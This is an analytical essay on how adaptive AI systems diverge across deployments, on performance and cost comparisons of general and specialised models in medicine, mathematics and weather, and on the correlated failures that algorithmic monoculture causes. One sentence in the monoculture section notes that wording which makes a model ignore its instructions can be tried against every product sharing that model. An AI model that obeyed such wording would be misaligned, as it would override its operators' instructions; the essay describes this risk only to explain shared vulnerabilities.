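Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, consider medical software that continues to learn after hospitals install it. They point out that most of the debate about such software had concerned change over time, with much less attention to differences between copies. Hospitals have different patients, procedures and ways of recording data, so if each copy learns from its own hospital's records, the copies will gradually diverge. Eventually, the same patient data will probably produce different outputs at different hospitals. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how quickly real copies diverge.

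When copies of a system diverge, doctors find it harder to know how far to rely on a result. A patient who moves to another hospital may face different risks from what looks like the same product. Someone has to monitor every copy as well as the product as a whole, and the more copies there are, the more likely one will go badly wrong.

Developers can sometimes prevent divergence with federated learning, in which many hospitals train a single shared model without pooling their raw data. But federated learning needs computing equipment and standard data formats that some hospitals can't afford, and with implanted devices the constant exchange of updates adds risks to privacy and safety. A model that suits all sites on average may also do worse at a particular site than one that learned there. Symptoms and side effects vary between groups of patients, so the shared model may work best for the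 largest group. Hatherley and Sparrow therefore treat sameness as something developers and regulators have to weigh against the quality of care for particular patients.

In an example Ferrario took from other researchers, two hospitals buy copies of a tool that detects small fractures in X-rays. One retrains its copy often on careful, varied data, and the other retrains rarely and checks little. The copies' levels diverge, so they stop being the same system. This case is easy to judge because one copy is worse. It is harder when both hospitals maintain their copies well. Each copy might reach 92 percent accuracy on its own hospital's patients and 85 percent on the other's. If each hospital tests on its own patients, the levels match, even though the copies would often disagree about the same X-ray. On a shared test set, the levels might or might not match, depending on whose patients it includes.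 Ferrario's checklist includes the test data for reasons like this, and an auditor should examine that data before accepting two equal scores as a match.

### Whether an organisation follows its own rule

Glukhov asks people to state the rule they use to judge sameness, but this would achieve little if organisations then followed a different rule. Case (2026), in *Operational Identity*, proposes an audit to detect this mismatch. Case writes about record systems rather than AI models, but the method also applies to any organisation that keeps records of its AI systems.

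The auditor sorts the same records twice, first by which ones should refer to the same thing under the declared rule, and then by what the software actually does, such as which identifier it gives each record. Case's main example is a database of legal rules that contains an original rule, a version with renumbered sections and a version with one sentence reworded for clarity. The organisation has declared that a rule remains the same as long as its content does, so all three records refer to one rule. But the software updates a version field with every edit and issues a new rule identifier whenever that field changes, so in practice the database has three rules. Each record may be accurate, and an ordinary consistency check would find nothing wrong.

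The software fails if it separates any two records that the declaration groups together, and the auditor can show that pair as proof. It passes if there is no such pair. If the auditor lacks the necessary information, the verdict is "indeterminate", which Case insists should not be treated as a pass. A pass can also expire if later entries in the history show that two records the software separates refer to the same thing.

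An AI provider might declare that changing a safety filter does not create a new system, but still start a new file in its incident database after every filter change. Complaints from before and after a change would never appear together, so a recurring fault could look like several isolated ones, a problem that Case's audit would catch.

The audit checks only for wrongful splits, because a mechanism that fails to separate two things may be harmless if another mechanism separates them. It would therefore miss the opposite error, in which an organisation declares that a new model makes a new system but files both models under one product name. This is a serious gap for AI products, since the difficulty with Watson was that one name covered several systems. The audit also covers only the mechanisms and uses that the organisation discloses or the auditor discovers, so an undisclosed use of the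 version field could overturn a pass.

### Whether one rule can serve every purpose

Two products can contain the same model and still be separate deployments, because a model and a deployment are different objects. AI systems therefore don't seem to require relative identity. Some philosophers think that sameness is always relative to a kind of thing, so *x* and *y* can be the same *F* but not the same *G* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Relative Identity*, 2002). On this view, the two products themselves could be the same model but not the same deployment. *Relative Identity and the Number of Artifacts* (Carrara, 2009) considers a weaker claim, which goes back to Gottlob Frege, that a count always depends on a concept of what counts as one unit. For example, the same pile on a table is one pack or fifty-two cards. Carrara denies that relative identity follows from this claim.

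A single rule could still be the best one for all practical purposes, and Ferrario intends his to be used widely, including for comparing bids in procurement and for deciding after an incident whether a correction to one system should extend to others. The rule suits procurement well. A clinic choosing between two note-taking tools wants to know whether they do the same job to the same standard, and has less reason to care whose model each one uses.

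Incidents require a different criterion. Suppose the vendor with three products discovers that its model often reads 3/4 as 4 March when the writer meant 3 April. Ferrario's procedure separates the contract assistant from the notes tool because their purposes differ, so the auditor records that evidence about one does not carry over to the other. Yet both contain the faulty parameters. A competitor's notes tool might match the vendor's in purpose, profile and level, and so count as the same system, without having the fault. Ferrario's checklist includes version and configuration identifiers, but they don't determine whether two systems count as the same. To find the products that need correcting, the vendor has to trace which ones use those parameters or a version fine-tuned from them, then test each one for the fault.

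## How general and specialised systems compare on performance and cost

General-purpose models have overtaken many specialised systems since 2016, when IBM said its separate Watsons performed better because each was focused. Specialised systems still lead in some fields and often cost far less to run. Published comparisons are hard to compare with one another because they use "general" and "specialised" for three different designs.

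### Three designs

The simplest design uses a general model without changing its parameters. The organisation writes instructions for it and may let it search the web. In an adapted design, developers fit a general model to one task or field, either by fine-tuning it or by adding retrieval, tools and detailed rules. A single-task model learns only from the data of one task. Either an adapted model or a single-task model can be the core of a task-specific system, so customers cannot tell from a product's purpose which one they are buying.

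An unadapted general model relies on transfer for its accuracy. Training on textbooks, contracts, computer programs and conversations gives it grammar, facts and ways of working through a problem, which help it perform tasks it was not trained for and handle rare or oddly worded requests well. It is weaker when a task depends on information missing from public text. For example, it lacks the information that one hospital sends repeat prescriptions to a separate queue, and it may give its answer in a form that the hospital's software cannot read. Longer instructions can supply some of what is missing, but the hospital then pays for the extra text with every request.

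Adapting a model with examples of the actual job teaches it local rules and the expected form of an answer. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's other abilities by changing parameters they depend on, an effect researchers call forgetting. Retrieval avoids this problem, but it fails when the search returns the wrong document.

Developers of a single-task model can build their knowledge of the task into its structure. For example, they can limit a classifier's outputs to the twelve categories it needs, or have a weather model represent the atmosphere as numbers on a grid. Such a model can also learn from records that were never written as text. But it doesn't benefit from training on other fields, does badly on inputs unlike its training data, and needs new data whenever the task changes.

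### Early results in finance and medicine

Within weeks, BloombergGPT, a language model built for finance, lost its lead on several financial tasks to GPT-4, OpenAI's general model. The financial-data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT in 2023. It has 50 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) describes it as well ahead of existing models on financial tasks. The study also compared the two models on the same public tests. GPT-4 did better at judging the tone of financial news, sorting headlines and answering questions about company reports, while BloombergGPT was still better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations.

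OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of training on Bloomberg's financial text from the effect of GPT-4's greater general ability. Measuring what specialisation adds requires two models that are otherwise the same.

Two papers on medical models came close to that. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) and its companion, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), compare models given further training on medical text or images with the models they were adapted from. The researchers chose the best prompt format and worked examples separately for each model, since a prompt that suits one may handicap another. They repeatedly resampled the test questions to estimate how much of each difference could be due to chance.

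None of the medically adapted models that handle images was consistently better than its base model, and most of the text-only ones weren't either. This held whether the models were given three worked examples or none. When the researchers tuned the prompt for the medical model alone and used it for both models, more of the medical models came out significantly ahead. Some of the improvement that developers had credited to medical training therefore probably came from the prompt. The tests were mostly questions with fixed answers, many of them about medical knowledge covered in textbooks and on websites, and general models have usually been trained on a good deal of that material.

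*Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports results more favourable to adaptation. In its tests of clinical reasoning, open medical models beat general LLaMA-2 models of the same size on every dataset. But the researchers tried out candidate prompts only on LLaMA-2 models, so the comparison does not use the best prompt for each model. The paired papers are better evidence on this point.

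The same study also found that general models were far behind the best existing system at marking disease names in medical text. GPT-4 scored 71.3 on F1, a measure that combines how many of the names a system finds with how many of its finds are correct, while the best existing system scored 90.0. Marking names correctly depends on the labelling scheme's conventions, such as whether "advanced" belongs to the name in "advanced lung cancer". A system learns those conventions more easily from labelled examples than from general medical knowledge.

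### Medical models in 2026

More recent medical models have a better record. MedGemma is Google's medical adaptation of its open general model Gemma 3, with sizes including 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images. The smallest version had about one five-hundredth of the computing cost of the most expensive model in the comparison. MedGemma scored only slightly lower on general tests than Gemma 3 models of the same size, so forgetting was a minor problem here.

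The advantage is smaller on written questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions. MedGemma 27B scored higher than two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, and MedGemma 4B outscored three of the five small models from other developers. The top four models were all general, and their scores were too close to rank them.

How a specialised model compares with general ones also depends on the kind of question. On *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatric tasks, the medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5 percent, close to the general models Gemini 2.5 Pro (80.2 percent) and DeepSeek-R1 (80.4 percent). It beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders but did worse on open-ended work, scoring 81.7 percent on management plans and 87.7 percent on sequences of linked questions, where the leading general models reached about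 96 percent.

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found a similar split among medical models. MedGemma 27B often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The researchers suggest that forgetting during fine-tuning and narrow training text may explain this. They also warn against concluding that medical fine-tuning is useless, because the medical models were often older and smaller than the general ones. The same caution applies to most of these rankings.

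A small model fine-tuned on a hospital's own labelled data can outperform much larger ones. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compared how well models sorted patients' online requests by what the patient wanted. MacBERT, a language model with 0.1 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on the hospital's records, beat both Qwen2.5-7B, a general model about seventy times its size, and HuatuoGPT-II, a medical model that reached an F1 of only 0.595. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since only MacBERT had seen the hospital's data. A Qwen model fine-tuned on the same records might have matched or beaten it. The result is still encouraging for a hospital that already has such records, because the sorting depended more on the hospital's administrative rules than on medical knowledge.

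The most contested comparison concerns OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' clinical questions and cites medical literature. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared it with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 real questions from doctors, and 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written each one. The general models could search the web but had little special prompting.

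The physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0 percent of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7 percent, and about equal in the rest. Across all three rivals (GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini), OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points on accuracy and 38.8 points on the quality of its sources. GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter than OpenEvidence's, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, which explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

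The study has two larger weaknesses. Its questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, who may tend to ask the kinds of questions it handles well. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and only 1.2 percent of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. On 187 questions from HealthBench, an independent test set, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but by a smaller margin of 14.1 points.

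*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that a team led by Eric Oermann at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, had found the opposite. General models beat both OpenEvidence and a rival product from UpToDate on 500 benchmark questions, with a panel of AI models grading the answers. Peer reviewers objected that general models had been trained on the answers to such questions. The team then added 100 questions based on real physicians' queries, and three physicians from a group of twelve rated each answer. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann said that the team stood by its results and had made the required disclosures.

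Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU questions came from a version of ChatGPT for organisations. Each kind of tool therefore did better on questions from people who had chosen that kind, and both results may be right. Doctors who use both kinds seem to divide their questions similarly. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes a difficult case to a general model.

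Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's win to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users, and say that general models could serve the same purpose. Their test compared an adapted system with unadapted ones, so it does not show that broad training is inferior. None of these medical comparisons establishes which design leads to better care, because they measure the quality of answers rather than patient outcomes.

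### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six hard problems that require full proofs and are worth 42 points in total. Google DeepMind entered the 2024 problems with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which worked in formal languages that let software check every step of a proof. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that human experts first had to translate the problems into these languages, and that the systems then needed two to three days of computation. The systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal.

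A year later, the company used a version of its general model Gemini. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and finished within the students' limit of 4.5 hours per session. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 human contestants won that year. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI had announced the same score for one of its own models.

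Google adapted Gemini for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by training it further on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, giving it a collection of good solutions, and adding general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. OpenAI maintained that its model was not specific to the olympiad and relied on general-purpose techniques, according to *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*. The two models scored the same number of points, so if OpenAI's account is correct, the adaptation gave Google no visible advantage.

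Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six Olympiad problems in 2026. It is the lightest of three models in its family, so the perfect score did not require the company's largest model. Huawei also announced a perfect result, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

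The problems, the developers and the amount of computation all changed during the two-year rise from 28 to 42 points, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, exact formal reasoning, the specialised systems' main theoretical advantage, was not enough to keep them ahead. Formal reasoning remains useful because a computer can check a formal proof, whereas the 2025 proofs needed human graders. Luong and Lockhart say that Google is still developing its formal systems, and they expect the two approaches to work together.

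### Hurricanes and board games

In weather forecasting, by contrast, Google DeepMind has built a specialised model, WeatherNext, which predicts a tropical storm's path, strength and wind structure. Google DeepMind (2026) says that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that previously took about a decade.

The US National Hurricane Center can consult every leading model before issuing the official American forecasts, so those forecasts are a demanding standard of comparison. In the 2025 season, DeepMind's model ranked first for accuracy and the official forecast second, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In 2026, up to September 6, the model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days, and predicted storm strength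 about as well, as Michael Lowry reported in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

In October the model correctly forecast Hurricane Isaias's landfall on the US Gulf Coast when conventional models did not (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm is weak evidence, but this result is consistent with the model's record over two seasons. The hurricane center ranks the model among its best tools, though human forecasters still make the final decision (eNCA, 2026, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*).

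These rivals were physical simulations, other weather models and human experts. None was a chatbot, so the results show that a specialised AI model can be the best forecaster available, but not how a general model would do with the same data. It would probably do badly, because the input is a huge set of measurements on a grid. A language model would have to take these in as text, and most of what it has learned from books and websites would not help it predict how the measurements will change.

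Specialised systems have similar advantages in board games. A chess engine has the rules written into it, so it evaluates only legal moves, and it can produce almost unlimited training data by playing against itself. It uses its computation to compare positions many moves ahead. A language model given a written list of moves has to reconstruct the board from it, and uses billions of calculations to produce each word.

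General models are improving at games, but more slowly than at mathematics by one measure. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given test score fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. A company that wants both chess skill and conversation can let a language model call a chess engine as a tool, which is cheaper than teaching the language model to play as well as the engine.

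### Task features that predict the winner

The form of the data is probably the best guide to whether a general or a specialised model will perform better. General models have done well where the relevant knowledge is in public text, as with medical exams, financial news and mathematics. Specialised training has helped more with images and physical measurements, which make up less of most general models' training data. MedGemma's results fit this pattern, since its advantage over larger models was greatest on medical images.

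Which kind of system performs better also depends on the range of acceptable answers. Sorting requests into fixed categories and marking disease names both require following one scheme exactly, which a system can learn from a few thousand good examples. A treatment plan for a patient with several illnesses has to combine facts that may never have appeared together in any training set. Broad training is more useful for that kind of task, which would explain MedGemma's uneven scores in psychiatry.

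A specialised system also needs examples with known correct answers, and a task that stays the same long enough for those examples to be useful. Weather agencies have decades of records, and the atmosphere obeys the same physics each year. The rules of chess are also fixed. A hospital that reorganises its departments every few months would have to keep relabelling its data, and might do better with a general model that is given the current rules in a document.

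The age of the underlying model can matter more than all of this. BloombergGPT was trained on good financial data, but a stronger general model soon appeared, and many medical models in the HIV comparison were at the same disadvantage. Developers who can repeat their adaptation on each new general model are safer than those who trained a model once from scratch. These patterns come from a limited set of published tests, many of them run by people with an interest in the result, so a buyer considering a large contract should test both designs on its own work.

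### When a specialised system pays for itself

Suppose both designs do the job equally well. A specialised system usually costs more at the start, because someone has to collect examples, train the model and test it. It then costs less per request, because a small model needs less computation. If *F* is the extra fixed cost, *g* the cost of one request to the general model and *s* the cost of one request to the specialised system, the specialised system pays once the number of requests exceeds

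*N* = *F* / (*g* − *s*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a specialised system has a fixed cost of $200,000 and costs half a cent per request, while a general model costs 2 cents per request. The specialised system saves 1.5 cents per request, so it would recover its fixed cost after about 13.3 million requests ($200,000 divided by $0.015). That would take about nine months for a company with 50,000 requests a day and more than 36 years for a clinic with 1,000 a day.

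The rule depends heavily on the two systems being of equal quality. If the specialised system makes one extra mistake per hundred requests, and each mistake costs $2 to fix, this adds an average of 2 cents per request and cancels the saving. Including the cost of mistakes can also favour the specialised system if it is more accurate. Each system's cost per request should therefore include its error rate multiplied by the cost of an error.

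A company could use both systems, letting the specialised one try each request first and passing the hardest fifth to the general model. The average cost per request would be half a cent plus a fifth of 2 cents, or 0.9 cents, and the company would break even after about 18.2 million requests. This works only if the specialised system, or a router in front of it, can recognise the requests that system is likely to get wrong.

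Small models have advantages that the formula leaves out. They can answer faster, and some can run on a hospital's or factory's own computers, so sensitive records stay on site and the service keeps working when the internet connection fails. An organisation that holds its own copy also decides when to change versions. Some people prefer narrow systems for safety reasons. For an organisation that may not send its data to an outside provider, these advantages can settle the choice without a break-even calculation.

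Upkeep reduces the savings from a specialised system, because someone has to monitor it, repair it and retrain it when the task changes. If that costs $50,000 a year more than looking after the general model, the savings on the first 3.3 million requests each year only cover this extra upkeep. With 10 million requests a year, the company saves $150,000 and spends $50,000 of that on upkeep, so it recovers its $200,000 in two years instead of sixteen months.

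Upkeep grows with the number of systems. A company might have twenty tasks and 30 million requests a year, with two tasks receiving 10 million requests each and the other eighteen sharing the remaining 10 million. Specialised systems for the two busy tasks would pay for themselves in two years. A specialised system for any of the other eighteen would save about $8,300 a year, far less than its upkeep. The company should build two specialised systems and use a general model for the rest, even though building all twenty would give it the lowest cost per request. Fine-tuned adapters can reduce the hosting bill because one copy of a base model can serve several of them, but each task still needs its own data and tests.

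Falling prices make the calculation harder, because the general model may become cheap before the specialised system has earned back its cost. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In one example, the price of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Prices fall fastest when models first reach a score, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years.

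Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that prices fell much more slowly, by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with wide uncertainty. He used list prices per token (the word fragment by which providers charge), adjusted for the models' capability. The two estimates measure different things, since Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale.

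The table applies these rates to the illustrative figures, leaving out upkeep and keeping the specialised system's price at half a cent. The last column gives the steady volume at which the specialised system recovers its $200,000 just as the two prices become equal.

| Assumed fall in the general model's price | Time until it reaches half a cent | Requests needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, average) | 6.5 months | 63.6 million |
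| 4.7-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, two years after models first reach a score) | 11 months | 38.4 million |
| 40 percent a year (Zhu) | 2.7 years | 12.6 million |

In every row the total is about 34.4 million requests, more than two and a half times the figure at constant prices. The rate at which prices fall determines how long the company has to reach that total. The specialised system may get cheaper too, through better hardware or a smaller base model, which would give the company more time.

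A company gets the faster price falls only if it keeps changing models. Zhu found that the list price of a given model fell by only about 7 percent a year, and that nearly all the improvement came from new models entering the market. The company has to check that each new model still does the job, which is a form of upkeep for the general design. A lower price per token may also not lower the bill if the new model generates more tokens for the same task. Zhu could not establish a fall in the price per completed task, though his data on this covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's estimate.

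The trained parameters are the part of a company's investment in a specialised model most likely to lose value early. Labelled examples and good tests last longer, because the company can use them to adapt the next base model or to check whether a general model has become good enough.

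## Failures shared through one model and failures of many separate systems

A company that runs twenty tasks on one general model saves on upkeep, but a fault in that model can affect all twenty. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

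Some shared faults are errors the model learned in training, such as the misread dates in all three products of the vendor with forty customers. Others are weaknesses an attacker can exploit. Someone who finds wording that makes a model ignore its instructions can try it on every product that uses the model, though some products may have filters that block it. Shared faults can also come from an update, which can break forty deployments overnight even if they all passed their tests the day before.

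### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If they use identical systems and receive identical applications, they all reject the same 10 percent.

Among 100 qualified applicants, the three employers make 30 wrong rejections on average, whether their systems are independent or identical. Independent systems spread these rejections over about 27 people, nearly all of whom pass at another employer, while identical systems reject the same ten people three times each.

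Real systems usually fall between these extremes. For two employers with the same error rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between their errors, the chance that both wrongly reject an applicant is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence, and the second is the extra joint failure due to the correlation. With *p* = 10 percent and *ρ* = 0.5, the rate is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 percent. Applying to a second employer therefore cuts a qualified person's risk of being rejected by every employer they apply to from 10 percent to 5.5 percent, compared with 1 percent if the two employers' decisions were independent.

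With three or more systems, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often they all fail together. If the three employers give the same verdict on a random half of applicants and decide independently on the rest, any two have a correlation of 0.5, and all three wrongly reject the same 5.05 percent. If instead each applicant has their own chance of rejection, drawn from a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1), the same pairwise correlation gives 3.85 percent. An organisation that relies on three systems to back each other up should count how often all three fail together.

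### People whom every system rejects

Many employers buy screening software from the same few vendors. Job applicants are suing one of these vendors, Workday. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, note that 700 companies relied on another vendor, HireVue, in 2021. They define a systemic failure as a person being failed by every decision-maker, and they measure it by dividing the observed rate of such failures by the rate that independent errors would produce. The three identical employers score 100, because they all fail the same 10 percent of people, while independent errors would lead all three to fail the same person only 0.1 percent of the time. The ratio lets researchers compare systems of different accuracy, but it can mislead about how many people are harmed. Three identical systems that each fail 1 percent of people score 10,000, although they fail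 a tenth as many people.

Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether systems with shared components fail the same people more often. In one experiment, they trained models to make different predictions about the same people in US census data, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. They trained some sets of models on the same records and others on separate records from the same source. Accuracy was nearly the same, but the models trained on the same records generally had more systemic failures. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss it.

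The results for shared models were mixed. In one pair of tasks, systems had to detect from a photograph whether a celebrity was wearing earrings and whether they were wearing a necklace. The researchers expected the most joint failures from systems built on CLIP, a general image model, but found them in models trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs. They suspect that those models learned quirks of a small dataset and that CLIP's broader training helped to avoid this. Systems that left the general model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it failed together more often than fine-tuned ones. In tests with a language model, however, a light form of fine-tuning that left 99.92 percent of the parameters unchanged produced about as many joint failures as full fine-tuning. The number of parameters that two products share therefore does not reliably predict how often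 they will fail the same person.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) questions whether shared algorithms exclude more people from work. If the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people end up jobless whether employers use one algorithm or many. When firms share a ranking, the candidate who comes second at one firm can get the job at the next, because the first firm has already hired the top candidate. In the paper's smallest example, two firms hire in turn from three candidates. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out, whether the firms share one ranking or use two separate ones.

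This argument is correct for its setting and compatible with the arithmetic above, which assumes that each employer applies a pass mark and doesn't lower it to fill a vacancy. A first screening of applications often works like a pass mark, while the final choice is closer to Hedden and Raghavan's model. The argument has little force where the number of good outcomes isn't fixed. If the software at three hospitals misses the same tumour, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result.

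Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated both settings with real résumés. When each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, ranked by a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview from any of 20 firms. Independent random choices would have left out only 0.3 percent. Some of those excluded may have been poor candidates, since this part of the simulation did not account for their suitability.

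The researchers then gave 30 firms one job each and had them compete for 60 applicants. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the candidates it favoured had several offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to all 30 firms was about twice as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

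### A more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that employers can also lose from monoculture. In their basic model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, who makes mistakes independently of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Even when the algorithm is more accurate than the human evaluators and is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, both firms may hire better people on average if neither uses it.

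The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. With a shared ranking, it gets the algorithm's second choice, including any mistake in the ranking. An independent evaluator would take a fresh look at the remaining candidates. The theorem requires two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either one is still better on average than its own second choice.
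- The firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a weaker rival leaves better candidates behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own human evaluator. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm would do equally well with either. By the second condition, a firm with a human evaluator does better if its rival also uses a human. At that point, two firms with human evaluators therefore do better than two firms that share the algorithm. A slight further improvement makes the algorithm each firm's best choice, but is too small to close the gap.

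The loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked examples is small. In one example with three candidates, the average quality of hires is about 4 percent lower than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can also construct cases in which the total value becomes negative, since a bad hire may cost more than they produce. But sharing an algorithm doesn't always cause a loss. Under one standard model of ranking errors, it makes no difference, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off.

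*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there is not grave. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms using language models hired worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They hired best with the latest models from several companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

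Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms together can use more information than any one of them alone. They point out that a vendor could get the same benefit by combining many algorithms into one "ensemble" and selling it to everyone, although they are unsure whether this is practical. Such a product would be a single system containing many models, so the benefit of diversity depends on how many different judgements go into a decision, which may not match the number of products on the market.

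### Errors across vendors

Buying from a second vendor gives less protection than many customers would expect. Kim and colleagues measured how often two language models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random choices.

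Sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger, so most of the excess agreement also occurred between models from different companies. Accurate models agreed on their errors more than weak ones, even across developers. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. One model under two names would explain this, but the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

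*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found strong correlations between models' errors. It tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Mistakes in the answer key accounted for only a small part of the correlation.

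Averaging *N* answers whose errors have correlation *ρ* reduces random error only as much as averaging

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers would. Individual answers from different models in that study had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 of them were worth about 1.65 independent answers. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of a single model had a correlation of 0.679 on forecasting questions, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but using different models seems to have added surprisingly little.

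Some high correlations between models' errors are poor evidence that the models share misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters' errors on a question both include the same outcome, so they are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the outcomes are yes, two people who independently make up probabilities with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points have errors with a correlation of 0.8. The three models may well share misconceptions, but correlations this high could arise without them.

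*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excess agreement depends on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models, and on which models and questions the analyst chooses. Changing these can make the estimated monoculture almost disappear. For example, an analyst who assumes that all questions are equally hard will treat agreement on the hardest ones as a sign of monoculture, and will find less of it after allowing for differences in difficulty.

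The baseline matters to a researcher who wants to know whether shared training caused the errors, but much less to a hospital choosing a backup system, which needs to know how often both systems will fail on the same patient, whatever the cause. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate diversity. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, recommends measuring independence on the specific pair in use. The hospital can do this by running both systems on a few thousand of its own past cases and counting the cases that both get wrong.

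### Repairs, upkeep and connections

A shared model makes faults easier to repair. If the vendor corrects its model's date error, all forty customers can have the correction at once. If each customer had a separate system with the same fault and an independent 95 percent chance of fixing it within a month, the chance that all forty would fix it in that time would be 13 percent. On average, two would still have the fault.

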